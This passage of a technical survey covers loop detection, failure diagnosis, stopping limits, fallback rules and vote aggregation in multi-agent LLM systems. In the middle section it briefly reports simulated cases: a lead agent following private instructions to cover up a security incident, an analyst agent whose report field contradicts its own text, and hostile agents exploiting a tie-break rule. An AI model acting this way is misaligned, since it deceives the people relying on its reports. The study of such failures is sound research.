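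A set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops includes long division to hundreds of digits, logical paradoxes and puzzles about liars. Models tested on it produced two types of loop. In a numerical loop, a sequence of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, whole sentences recur, typically as the model writes that its answer may be wrong and tries again. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of the tasks, mostly in statement loops. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their thinking modes on, looped on about 5%, nearly always in numerical loops.

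Before a model enters a statement loop, it often repeats the same reasoning in different words. Duan and colleagues detected this in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. The traces began to cycle through the same few clusters while the wording was still changing.

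To turn this into a warning, a simple classifier gives each sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher if the hidden state resembles those found in loops. A single high score means little, so the program keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r).

Here r is the average score in normal traces. Scores above r raise the total, scores below it lower the total, and the total never falls below zero. The program raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. For example, suppose r is 0.2, the threshold is 1.0 and the total has to stay above it for three sentences:

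| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The isolated high score at sentence 2 has no effect. The later run of high scores lifts the total above 1.0 at sentence 5, and the alarm comes at sentence 7.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight open-weight models. It predicted 64–76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat. The warning came an average of 37 to 51 sentences ahead, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. The method also raised a false alarm on 24–34% of the traces that didn't loop. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger the alarm, it caught 72–86% of loops, but false alarms rose to 40–62%.

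The method needs access to hidden states, so customers who use a model through a provider's interface generally can't run it. Duan and colleagues designed it only for statement loops and tested it only on their own loop-prone tasks. An aggregator stuck on contradictory replies might show the same signal, since it would also keep rechecking and retrying, but they didn't test this.

### Diagnosing finished runs

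After a run, people or models can read the log and classify what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known scheme for this, MAST, which defines 14 failure modes. Its data set contains 1,642 annotated traces from seven popular multi-agent systems.

Human annotators who applied the scheme reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

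κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would make two annotators agree 80% of the time, a kappa of 0.88 means that they actually agreed 97.6% of the time. A language model labeled traces as well, so the shares below also reflect its errors.

Three of the 14 modes concern runs that go on too long or stop too soon:

| Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
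|---|---|
| An agent repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| An agent doesn't recognize that it should stop | 12.4% |
| The run ends too early | 6.2% |

Repeated steps and missed stopping conditions together make up 28.1% of the failures. This is an upper limit on stalls of these two kinds, because a system can repeat a step and still return an answer. MAST has no separate category for contradictory replies, so it can show that a run repeated steps but not that a disagreement caused the repetition.

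An engineer also needs to know where the failure began. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one where correcting a single action would have turned failure into success, and holds the agent that acted at that step responsible. In the paper's system, AgentLocate, a judge model reads the log and proposes the responsible agent and the decisive step. Three evaluators check the proposal and cast votes weighted by their confidence, and the researchers use the results to train the judge.

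With a 7-billion-parameter judge that read each log in full, AgentLocate achieved these results:

| Logs | Average length | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated teams | 8.6 steps | 69.1% | 38.1% |
| Hand-built teams | 50 steps | 62.5% | 16.7% |

On the short logs, an earlier method with the same model found the correct agent 31.0% of the time and the correct step 19.1% of the time. When the judge read the long logs one step at a time, it found the correct step more often, in 37.5% of cases, but the correct agent in only 50%. There are so few long logs that one case changes the result by about four percentage points. Stronger judges may do better, although GPT-4o was no more accurate than the small model on the short logs.

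The judges often blamed agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, when an earlier mistake first becomes visible. An aggregator runs last, so a judge might well blame it for a contradiction in the agents' outputs.

Parallel agents also expose a problem with the definition of a decisive step, which assumes that agents act one at a time. Suppose lemma 2 is false, so B's reply is correct. Changing either A's or C's reply to match B's would have fixed the run, because the majority would then have rejected both lemma 2 and the proof, and the verdicts would have been consistent. Under the definition, the decisive step is whichever of the two replies comes first in the log, even though A and C worked at the same time.

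### Noticing a contradiction and carrying on

Detecting a contradiction doesn't help if nothing happens as a result. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs of recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, in which agents acted for different people or organizations and held private information. Two of the 20 failure modes they describe are "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a contradiction but acts as if it hadn't, and "undrawn conclusion", in which an agent has conflicting information in its own records but never connects it.

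In one simulated security incident, the lead agent had private instructions to cover up what had happened, and it isolated the wrong server. An analyst agent whose records pointed to a different server told the lead about the conflict and asked it to isolate the right one, but the lead refused. The analyst then named the right server in the text of its report but entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated server. A program that compared only the two agents' entries in that field would have found that they agreed.

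In another case, an agent running an escrow service noticed that the buyer and the seller had given different tracking numbers, and it correctly withheld payment from the seller. But it accepted the seller's claim that the parcel had gone to the right postal code, although the seller's own record listed a different one. Under the rules, the agent should have issued a refund. It put the money on hold instead, so the dispute remained unsettled even though the agent had noticed the conflicting tracking numbers.

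Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. They relied partly on automated tagging, which may have missed some cases, and they make no claims about how often each failure occurs. Some of their agents also had conflicting interests or instructions to deceive, unlike the agents in a typical parallel system. The nearest available figure for aggregators comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose auditor found a neglected contradiction in 5.48% of medical runs.

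Checks did have consequences when the system enforced them. In some of the runs, a program compared two results and returned "FAIL" if they differed by too much, whatever the agents thought of the discrepancy. Masłowski and Chudziak's gate likewise withholds a draft automatically if the record supports too few of its sentences.

### What slips through, and what false alarms cost

An enforced check also enforces its mistakes, so the cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does next:

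| Detector | What it misses | Possible cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Output check | A fluent answer that hides a dispute | An unnecessary rerun |
| Pairwise comparison | Conflicts that need three or more claims | Another round of debate over compatible claims |
| Whole-set comparison | Claims that an agent never wrote down | The loss of valid claims |
| Loop prediction | Numerical loops, and long traces without the warning signal | The end of a trace that would have reached an answer |
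| Diagnosis of the log | Any chance to save the current run | Repairs to the wrong agent |

False alarms are a particular problem for loop prediction because it monitors every call and most calls don't loop. Duan and colleagues tested it on roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces. For one 14-billion-parameter model, it caught 76% of loops and raised false alarms on 28% of normal traces, so about 73% of its alarms would be correct on an equal mix.

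If 5% of an aggregator's calls loop, then out of 1,000 calls, the monitor would catch 38 of the 50 that loop but also raise an alarm on 266 of the 950 normal ones. Only one alarm in eight would be correct. If every alarm ended the trace, the system would interrupt seven good traces for each loop it stopped.

When Duan and colleagues detect a loop, they insert an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer". If an aggregator has received contradictory replies, that instruction could turn a stall into a fabricated consensus. An instruction to report the disagreement would be safer. A system could also wait for the text to start repeating before acting on the alarm, which would avoid interrupting most of the good traces but give up the early warning.

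## Limits and fallback rules that guarantee an ending

A hard limit ends a run without anyone having to predict whether it is stuck. A program counts tokens, rounds or seconds and stops the model at a set number. A limit alone leaves the user without an answer, so the system also needs a fallback. Berdoz and colleagues' number games had a round limit but no fallback, so every timeout left the group without a number.

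### Limits on tokens, rounds and time

| Limit | What triggers it | What the system has left | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One model call reaches its maximum length | A trace that breaks off, usually before the answer | The answer the model might have written next |
| Rounds | The agents have revised their replies a set number of times | Complete replies that may still contradict each other | Agreement that a later round might have brought |
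| Time | The clock reaches a deadline | Whatever replies have arrived | Replies from slow agents |

According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, designers usually cap the rounds of a consensus process to prevent infinite loops. But one limit rarely suits every question. Ruan and colleagues found that agents needed an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 4.1 rounds on the harder AIME problems. A limit of four rounds is generous for GSM8K but too short for many AIME problems.

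Time limits have the same weakness. On AIME, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round on average and the slowest took 370.6. A one-minute deadline would usually exclude the slowest model's reply, which might be the only correct one.

### A workflow that cannot deadlock

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, a developer writes one program for the whole group, and software derives a separate program for each agent. In the paper's example, two models judge whether a diagnosis such as sepsis fits a patient's notes:

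1. Each model assesses the notes independently, and the second sends its verdict to the first.
2. If the verdicts differ, the models exchange verdicts and reasons, and both reconsider.
3. Ordinary code compares the new verdicts and adds one to a round counter.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the verdicts match or the counter reaches its limit. The workflow then returns the shared verdict or, if there is none, "unknown".

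This workflow could deadlock if the first agent left the loop while the second was still waiting for a message. In the derived programs, the first agent prevents this by telling the second before each round whether the loop continues. Every decision in the language belongs to one agent, which announces it to all the agents it affects. A computer-checked proof shows that any unfinished run of the derived programs can still be completed.

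Proving that a workflow can be completed doesn't guarantee that it will be. The proof treats a model call as a single step and considers only runs that finish. If one model rechecks the notes forever, its program never sends the next message, and the other agent keeps waiting. The round limit doesn't help, because the counter goes up only after both models have replied. If the code failed to increment the counter, the workflow would still be free of deadlock but could loop forever.

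A time limit on each call would close this gap, though the paper leaves timeouts to future work. The two models work in parallel, so with at most R rounds of reconsideration and a limit of T per call, the model calls take at most (R + 1)T. Five rounds and two minutes per call give a maximum of 12 minutes. Allowing three attempts per call raises the maximum to 36 minutes, and allowing unlimited retries removes it.

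### Stopping with a recorded reason

A time limit ends a call but doesn't show what went wrong. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) presents an agent that gives a reason when it stops. An ordinary tool-using agent alternates between writing a thought and taking an action, such as a search, until it decides it has finished. If it never decides, only an outside limit ends the run.

VReAct adds separate checks on the plan, the individual steps and the final answer, and a controller written in ordinary code enforces their verdicts. Each stage allows a limited number of rejections. After that limit, the controller abstains and reports which stage failed, with the evidence that the check examined. For example, a programming agent whose patch fails three times would stop and report that its second edit could not be applied, even though a fourth attempt might have produced an answer.

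Afoud and Wu tested part of the design on five questions that required facts from several documents, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions without checks answered none of the questions. Every run reached the 12-step limit when there was one, and otherwise repeated the same tool call until the provider cut it off. The simplest version with checks answered correctly in eight of ten attempts and abstained in the other two.

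This evidence is thin because the ten attempts were five questions run twice, and the second pass reproduced the first exactly, so the real score is four out of five. The checked version also refused to repeat an identical action, and Afoud and Wu accept that this alone may have prevented the loops. The reasons it recorded were less useful than promised, because whenever the system declined to give a final answer, the reason was that a check had found no answer to examine.

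In exploratory runs with two larger models, agents without checks did finish on their own. On harder questions, though, they sometimes gave fluent wrong answers, which a step limit does not prevent.

### Waiting for agreement that lasts

Stopping too early is also a risk, because a majority may be temporary. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

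Their protocol, Aegean, requires agreement to last:

1. The agents elect a leader, which sends the question to everyone.
2. Each agent solves it, and the leader waits for replies from a majority of the agents.
3. The leader sends these replies and their reasoning to all the agents, which write revised solutions.
4. The leader collects revised solutions from a majority and counts how many give the same answer.
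5. If at least α agents have given the same answer for β rounds in a row, the leader returns it and cancels any work still in progress. Otherwise, the protocol goes back to step 3.

With α = 2 and β = 2, the example could continue like this:

| Round | Answers | Majority answer | Rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 17, 13 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 13, 17, 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 13, 17, 13 | 13 | 2, so the leader returns 13 |

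One confirming round was worth the extra time in the tests, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 85% with β = 1 to about 98% with β = 2. Larger values brought no further gain, and β = 4 took twice as long as β = 1.

Agents can keep agreeing on an answer while disagreeing about the reasons. Suppose the three proof checkers use Aegean and none of them changes position. If the leader compares only their verdicts on the proof, it returns "invalid" after two rounds, even though B and C blame different lemmas. If it compares complete replies, no two ever match, so the condition is never met.

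### What Aegean's guarantees assume

Ruan and colleagues prove two properties of the Aegean protocol, under assumptions about failures, timing and the agents' reasoning. Safety means that any answer Aegean returns is at least as good as the best first attempt from some majority of the agents, and that later answers are never worse than earlier ones. Liveness means that the protocol eventually returns an answer.

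The proofs hold only if a majority of the agents keep working and any agent that fails stops replying, so they don't cover a Byzantine agent that sends misleading replies.

Messages must also arrive within some fixed time once the network has settled down. No protocol can avoid such assumptions entirely. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a 1985 theorem by Fischer and colleagues, which shows that no deterministic agreement protocol is certain to finish if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail. This is because the others can't tell a failed participant from a slow one. A deadline ends the wait by treating both as failed, at the risk of discarding a reply that was about to arrive.

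The least plausible assumption is that an agent that reads several solutions will write one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by showing DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's accuracy on AIME rose from 3% to 54.4%. But DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70% of the problems before the exchange, so Llama should have reached at least 70% if the assumption held. On some problems, Llama must have read a correct solution and still given a wrong answer.

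The liveness proof also leaves out the rule that makes agreement stable. It shows that the leader can return an answer after two rounds of revision, but α and β are additional conditions that the agents may never meet. The experiments used a limit of five rounds, which ends the run if a dispute persists.

Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than a system that waited for every agent in each round and then took a majority vote. The largest gain came on AIME under heavy load, when requests were queuing behind slow agents and the slower system could run up to six rounds. With commercial models, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times faster. Its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the slower system's. The largest loss was on Olympiad problems, where accuracy fell from 49.5% to 47%. Aegean saved most of the time by not waiting for slow agents or running unnecessary rounds, so these figures don't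 measure how well it handles disputes.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A running score can replace the fixed number of confirming rounds. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Andrea Morandi adapts a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, a judge model gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how far the agents have converged. The system then updates a total:

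new total = old total + ln(f₁(s)/f₀(s)).

Here f₁(s) measures how common the score s is in debates that have converged, and f₀(s) how common it is in debates that haven't. The designer estimates both from earlier debates. A score more common in converged debates raises the total, and one more common in unresolved debates lowers it.

The debate stops when the total reaches one of two thresholds. Let a be the acceptable rate of declaring consensus when there is none, and b the acceptable rate of missing a real consensus. The system reports consensus if the total reaches ln((1 − b)/a), and no consensus if it falls to ln(b/(1 − a)). With a and b both at 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94.

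In Morandi's numerical example, the judge's average score is 0.67 for converged debates and 0.37 for the others. With the distributions he uses, a score of s adds 2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s) − 0.58 to the total:

| Scores | Total after each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.71 | Consensus after one round |
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.90, 2.39, 4.53 | Consensus after three rounds |
| 0.20 | −3.93 | No consensus after one round |
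| 0.52 every time | Close to 0 | Neither threshold crossed |

The last row shows why the method still needs a limit, which Morandi sets at eight rounds. The system always returns its best available answer, labeled "consensus", "no-consensus" or "capped". "No-consensus" means the debate was clearly failing to converge, while "capped" means only that it ran out of rounds. An operator who ignores the label could mistake a disputed answer for an ordinary one. Morandi recommends passing "no-consensus" cases to a stronger model, a larger group or a person.

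The most favorable results come from simulated debates, in which the rule stopped after 2.4 to 2.6 rounds on average, correctly classified about 98% of debates as converged or not, and reported no consensus in 23–38%. The simulations used random numbers as scores and involved no language model. Morandi had chosen the distributions of those numbers to give the average number of rounds he was planning for.

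He also ran real debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 200 questions from each of two benchmarks:

| | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds with the sequential test | 1.01 | 7.99 |
| Model calls per question | 4.1 | 32.0 |
| Accuracy with the sequential test | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy after five rounds of debate (15 calls) | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy of one vote without debate (3 calls) | 99.0% | 94.4% |

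On MMLU, the test ran to its limit on 99.5% of questions. Morandi had set it up for the real debates to distinguish correct from incorrect convergence, but the judge's scores were too similar to do this. They averaged 0.95 for debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended in a right one, so the total hardly moved. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance, so the single vote is the best choice on both benchmarks because it was the cheapest.

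### Choosing a fallback

Some methods, such as the trimming filter that Anand and Pappas tested, reduce how often a fallback is needed, but the agents can still reach the limit without agreeing. Systems differ in what they output when that happens.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *MediHive*, had five agents revise their answers to medical questions until at least 80% agreed for two rounds in a row. If the agents reach the round limit first, a program adds up the confidence behind each answer:

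S(x) = the sum of cᵢ over all agents i whose final answer is x.

Here cᵢ is agent i's confidence, between 0 and 1, and the program returns the answer with the highest total. Without this weighting, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.4% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 76.6% on another. Wang and Yang didn't test whether differences of this size could be due to chance. The agents rate their own confidence, and in some cases all five were highly confident in the same wrong answer.

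*Federation of Agents* (Giusti, Werner and colleagues, 2025) sets a deadline for a group of agents to agree. If they miss it, a coordinator either accepts the draft that its scoring function rates highest or gives the task to another agent. The paper describes both as ways to prevent deadlock, but reassigning the task also restarts the time limit, so it guarantees an ending only if the system limits the number of reassignments.

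A system can also choose an answer at random. An appendix to *ARLArena* (2026) describes a debate that ends when more than half the agents agree. If no majority has formed by the last round, the program picks one of the final candidates at random.

Suppose the three proof checkers have reached their limit and the system treats each complete reply as one answer, so no two checkers give the same answer. A, B and C report confidence of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5, and a scoring function rates their replies 6, 8 and 7 out of 10.

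| Fallback | Output | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Summed confidence | A's reply: the proof is valid | Protection against an overconfident agent |
| Highest-scoring draft | B's reply: the proof is invalid because lemma 2 is false | The objections in the other drafts |
| Random draw | "Valid" with probability 1/3, "invalid" with probability 2/3 | Repeatability, since a second run may reverse the verdict |
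| "Unknown" | No verdict | Everything the checkers found out |
| Referral to a person | The three replies | Speed, and the person's time |

The same replies can therefore certify the proof, reject it or leave it undecided, depending on which rule the designer chose before any checker read the proof.

The details of a rule also affect the result. If the program adds up confidence separately for each question, each lemma passes by 1.45 to 0.5, but "invalid" beats "valid" by 1.0 to 0.95. The program then accepts both lemmas but rejects the proof, which is the discursive dilemma again. If C's confidence were 0.4 instead of 0.5, "valid" would win by 0.95 to 0.9 and the contradiction would disappear. Such a small difference in self-reported confidence is a poor basis for certifying a proof.

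Agents that know a tie-break rule can exploit it. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* describes a protocol that originally settled ties by a published order of verdicts. In one case the paper describes, five of eight honest agents vote "insufficient" and three vote "support". Two hostile agents also vote "support", creating a tie. The published order favors "support", so the protocol certifies the verdict that most honest agents rejected. The protocol now requires a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that ended in a decision by no more than two percentage points.

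A fallback that calls a model can also fail to finish. The moderator in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which picks the most likely answer after a failed debate, could run out of tokens, so it needs its own limit and a further fallback. The last fallback should be a rule that a short program can carry out without a model, such as returning "unknown" together with the original replies. Including the replies preserves more information than returning "unknown" alone, though the result is less readable than the divergence report that Masłowski and Chudziak's gate publishes.

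### Handing the question to a person

A system that can refer questions to a person needs a rule for when to do it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, let the user set a maximum rate of wrong answers. After each round, the system finds the k earlier debates that most resemble the current one and calculates a cautious estimate of the probability that its answer is right:

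estimate = share of the k debates that were right − b − √(ln(Tm/δ)/(2k)).

The term b allows for differences between the earlier debates and the current one. The last term allows for chance in a limited sample. T is the maximum number of rounds, m is the number of values of k that the system tries, and δ is the accepted probability that the estimates are too high. If the estimate reaches a threshold derived from the user's maximum, the system answers. If not, the agents debate for another round. If the estimate is still below the threshold after the last round, the system passes the question to a person.

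The experiments used T = 4, m = 3, δ = 0.03 and values of k up to 512. With k = 512, the last term is √(ln 400/1024), or about 0.076. To meet a threshold of 0.90, at least 500 of the 512 similar debates must have been right, even if b is zero. Above a threshold of 0.924, the system would refer every question to a person, because even 512 correct debates out of 512 wouldn't be enough. A user who wants a stricter guarantee therefore needs more past debates with known answers.

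Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks with three models. On the benchmarks where the system answered questions itself, it handled up to 84% of them and was right up to 96% of the time. It left the questions on the hardest benchmarks to people. Its rate of wrong answers was 9–12% of the permitted rate, largely because the researchers had chosen the permitted rates to keep errors at about a tenth of the maximum. Simpler thresholds performed about as well once the researchers had tuned them for each task. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the earlier ones and the allowance b is large enough.

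A referral ends the models' work, but the user still has to wait. ZipperGen, the software that accompanies *Provable Coordination*, stores each open request to a person in a database, so a restarted workflow can continue from the same point. The person may still never reply, so if the user needs a result by a certain time, the referral also needs a deadline and a default. For a disputed proof, the default could be to leave it marked "unverified" until someone has checked the two lemmas.

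## Methods that try to find out which agent is right

A fallback ends a run without establishing which agent is right. To establish that, an aggregator needs evidence, which can come from the agents' past accuracy, their reasoning traces, their search records, or a test that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, such as running a program.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

The cheapest evidence is each agent's track record. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive a rule called Optimal Weight for questions with K possible answers. If agent i is right with probability xᵢ, its vote has the weight

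wᵢ = ln((K − 1)xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

The aggregator adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose all K answers are equally likely before anyone votes, and an agent that makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. An agent then votes for the right answer with probability x and for each wrong answer with probability (1 − x)/(K − 1). Its vote multiplies the odds of its answer against any other by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is (K − 1)x/(1 − x). If the agents' errors are independent, the ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

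For example, suppose a checker that is right 90% of the time calls a proof valid, and two checkers that are each right 60% of the time call it invalid. With two possible answers, the accurate checker gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and each weak one gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. "Valid" wins by 2.20 to 0.81 and has an 80% chance of being right. It would take six weak checkers to outvote the accurate one.

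When a question has more possible answers, two weak agents are less likely to make the same mistake by chance, so their agreement counts for more:

| Possible answers | Weight of the accurate agent | Combined weight of two weak agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 5.21 |

Weighting removes the discursive dilemma only if one agent outweighs the other two combined. If A does, the aggregator accepts both lemmas and the proof, as A does. If no agent does, the aggregator accepts both lemmas but rejects the proof, as an unweighted vote would. Ai and colleagues prove that their rule is more accurate than any single agent unless one agent outweighs all the others combined. So with these three replies, the weighted verdicts are consistent only when the aggregator could have reached the same verdicts by copying its best agent.

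The rule is the most accurate one possible if the designer knows every agent's accuracy and the agents' errors are independent, but neither condition is likely to hold in practice. Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy without an answer key, for example from how often the agents agree with each other. With four models from 2024, weighted voting scored 90.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 89.3% for majority voting. It also scored 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points higher on two other data sets. But the best single model scored 91.0% on MMLU, so a designer who knew which model that was would have done better using it alone.

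Ai and colleagues also extend the rule to questions of varying difficulty, where agents fail together on the hard ones. The extended model still assumes that no agent is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one, so it leaves out questions that mislead most of the agents, where voting does the most damage.

### When the majority shares an error

Yang and colleagues call a shared error that outvotes the right answer "confabulation consensus". For a group of N agents, the formula that Batra and colleagues used for the effective number of independent agents becomes

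N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is again the correlation between the agents' correctness. With ρ = 0.25, eight agents are worth 2.9, and no group is worth more than four, however large it is.

Larger groups can make it harder for a correct minority to prevail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that a correct minority prevailed over a wrong initial majority in 7.87% of debates with three agents but only 2.50% with seven. From three agents to seven, the share of debates in which the group overrode a correct minority and ended with a wrong answer rose from 11.37% to 17.70%.

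A separate aggregator may also follow the majority. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), software engineer agents correctly traced a fault to a bug, while analyst agents favored a different remedy. The moderator sometimes sided with an analyst majority even when its instructions gave it the opposite view.

Reading the agents' traces sometimes helps. *PoTRE* (2026) tested an aggregator on questions where one of four agents had the right answer and at least two others agreed on a wrong one. The aggregator recovered the right answer in 22–41% of these cases, while a majority vote would have recovered none. Having the agents question each other can also help, but *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (2026) reports that this also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

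### Comparing traces where they part

Yang and colleagues' system, AgentAuditor, narrows the aggregator's task to the points where the agents' reasoning diverges:

1. A program cuts each reasoning trace into short steps, such as one claim or one calculation.
2. It merges the traces into a tree. If a step is close enough in meaning to one already at that point, the two share a place in the tree. Otherwise, the new step starts a branch.
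3. It marks every point where the tree splits.
4. At the first split, an auditor model reads the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each branch. The auditor checks the facts, the logic, the constraints in the question and any added assumptions, then chooses a branch.
5. It does the same at each later split until it reaches a final answer.

In one example, three agents work out how many pizzas to buy for six friends. Cheese and pepperoni pizzas have different numbers of slices. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them into pizzas, and another counts a seventh person. The auditor rejects each of these branches at the step where its mistake occurs and keeps the third agent's answer of six pizzas.

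A wrong choice at an early split can permanently discard the right answer. To reduce this risk, the system can keep several branches open and compare their final answers.

Yang and colleagues train the auditor to favor the right branch, using splits where one branch leads to the known right answer and another to a wrong one. The examples include both right and wrong majorities, because an auditor trained only on wrong majorities could learn to choose the less popular branch without reading it.

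AgentAuditor replaced the final step of four existing multi-agent systems in tests on four benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 56.3% for majority voting and 55.8% for a model judge that read the replies in full. The gain over voting ranged from 1.0 to 5.7 percentage points on individual benchmarks. The largest gain came on a competition set that appears to have only 83 problems, so 5.7 points is about five problems.

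The advantage over the judge comes partly from training, as a test on two question-answering sets shows:

| Final step | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Model judge | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% |

The trained auditor also overruled the vote less often than the judge did, and was right more often when it did so. On TriviaQA questions where the agents disagreed, the auditor overruled the vote 25.6% of the time, and its answer was right in 38.8% of those cases. The judge overruled the vote 45.7% of the time and was right in 29.8% of those cases. The accuracy figures imply that the vote had been right in about 13% of the cases where the auditor overruled it, compared with about 35% for the judge.

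AgentAuditor can only choose among the agents' answers, so it can't correct a case where all of them are wrong. When majority voting failed, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83% of cases on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. In those cases, better agents would help more than a better auditor. The tests used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and on school arithmetic the gain over voting shrank from 3–4 points with the weakest model to less than one point with the strongest.

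### An audit of the two lemmas

Suppose the three proof checkers examine lemma 1 and then lemma 2. Their traces split at lemma 1, where only C objects. If the auditor rejects C's objection, it reaches a second split at lemma 2, where B objects and A doesn't.

| C's objection to lemma 1 | B's objection to lemma 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Rejected | A's reply: the proof is valid |
| Rejected | Upheld | B's reply: lemma 2 is false, so the proof is invalid |
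| Upheld | Not examined | C's reply: lemma 1 is false, so the proof is invalid |

Every path through the audit ends in one checker's reply, so the result is always consistent. Like premise-based voting, the audit settles the lemmas before the proof, but it examines the objections instead of counting supporters. If C is right about lemma 1, the auditor follows C's branch, which accepts lemma 2, and never examines B's objection to it. The verdict on the proof is still correct, but a mathematician who repaired lemma 1 might not learn that lemma 2 was also false.

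Each split also gives the auditor another chance to make a mistake. If it judges each objection correctly 90% of the time, it passes a valid proof with two disputed lemmas 81% of the time. With ten disputed lemmas, that falls to 35%.

The merging step could fail before the auditor reads anything. "Lemma 2 holds" and "lemma 2 does not hold" share most of their words. If the program treats them as close enough in meaning to merge, the dispute disappears from the tree.

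### Searching the agents' full records

When agents search the web, the evidence that would settle a dispute may be on a page that one of them read but didn't mention in its answer. Eight long search records are usually too much for a model to read at once. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* presents AggAgent, an aggregator with tools to retrieve the agents' final answers, search one agent's record for keywords, and read a chosen part of that record in full. AggAgent typically starts with the answers, notes where they conflict, looks up the evidence behind the conflicting claims, and then writes its own answer.

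The researchers tested AggAgent on six benchmarks with three models. The same model ran each question eight times and then served as the aggregator. These are the average scores:

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Answer with the highest self-reported confidence | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| New answer from the eight final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
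| New answer from summaries of the records | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 41% for summarizing every record. It also scored higher than a version that retrieved passages only once before writing, which suggests that following up on conflicts is useful. Hiding the agents' private reasoning from the aggregator lowered its score by 0.03 to 2.8 points, so most of the useful evidence was in the search results.

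AggAgent made its largest gains on the two of the six benchmarks that ask for long reports. On the four with definite answers, it beat the method that read only the final answers by 2.3 to 2.8 points on average, or about four questions per benchmark. The larger gains reported for AggAgent therefore come in large part from collecting useful material from several reports, not from settling contradictions.

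The researchers also classified MiniMax-M2.5's failures in cases where at least one of the eight runs was right. Two benchmarks had only two or three such cases. The other two had larger samples:

| Cause of failure | Expert questions (19 cases) | Multi-answer searches (45 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator misread or ignored evidence it had found | 68.4% | 57.7% |
| Plausible but wrong runs misled it | 10.5% | 11.5% |
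| It didn't find the decisive passage | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| It failed to combine correct pieces | 10.5% | 19.2% |

Three of the four percentages in the last column fit a sample of 26 cases better than one of 45. Still, in both samples the aggregator usually had access to the evidence when it failed. Unresolved conflict accounted for only about a tenth of the failures.

### Choosing a reply or writing a new one

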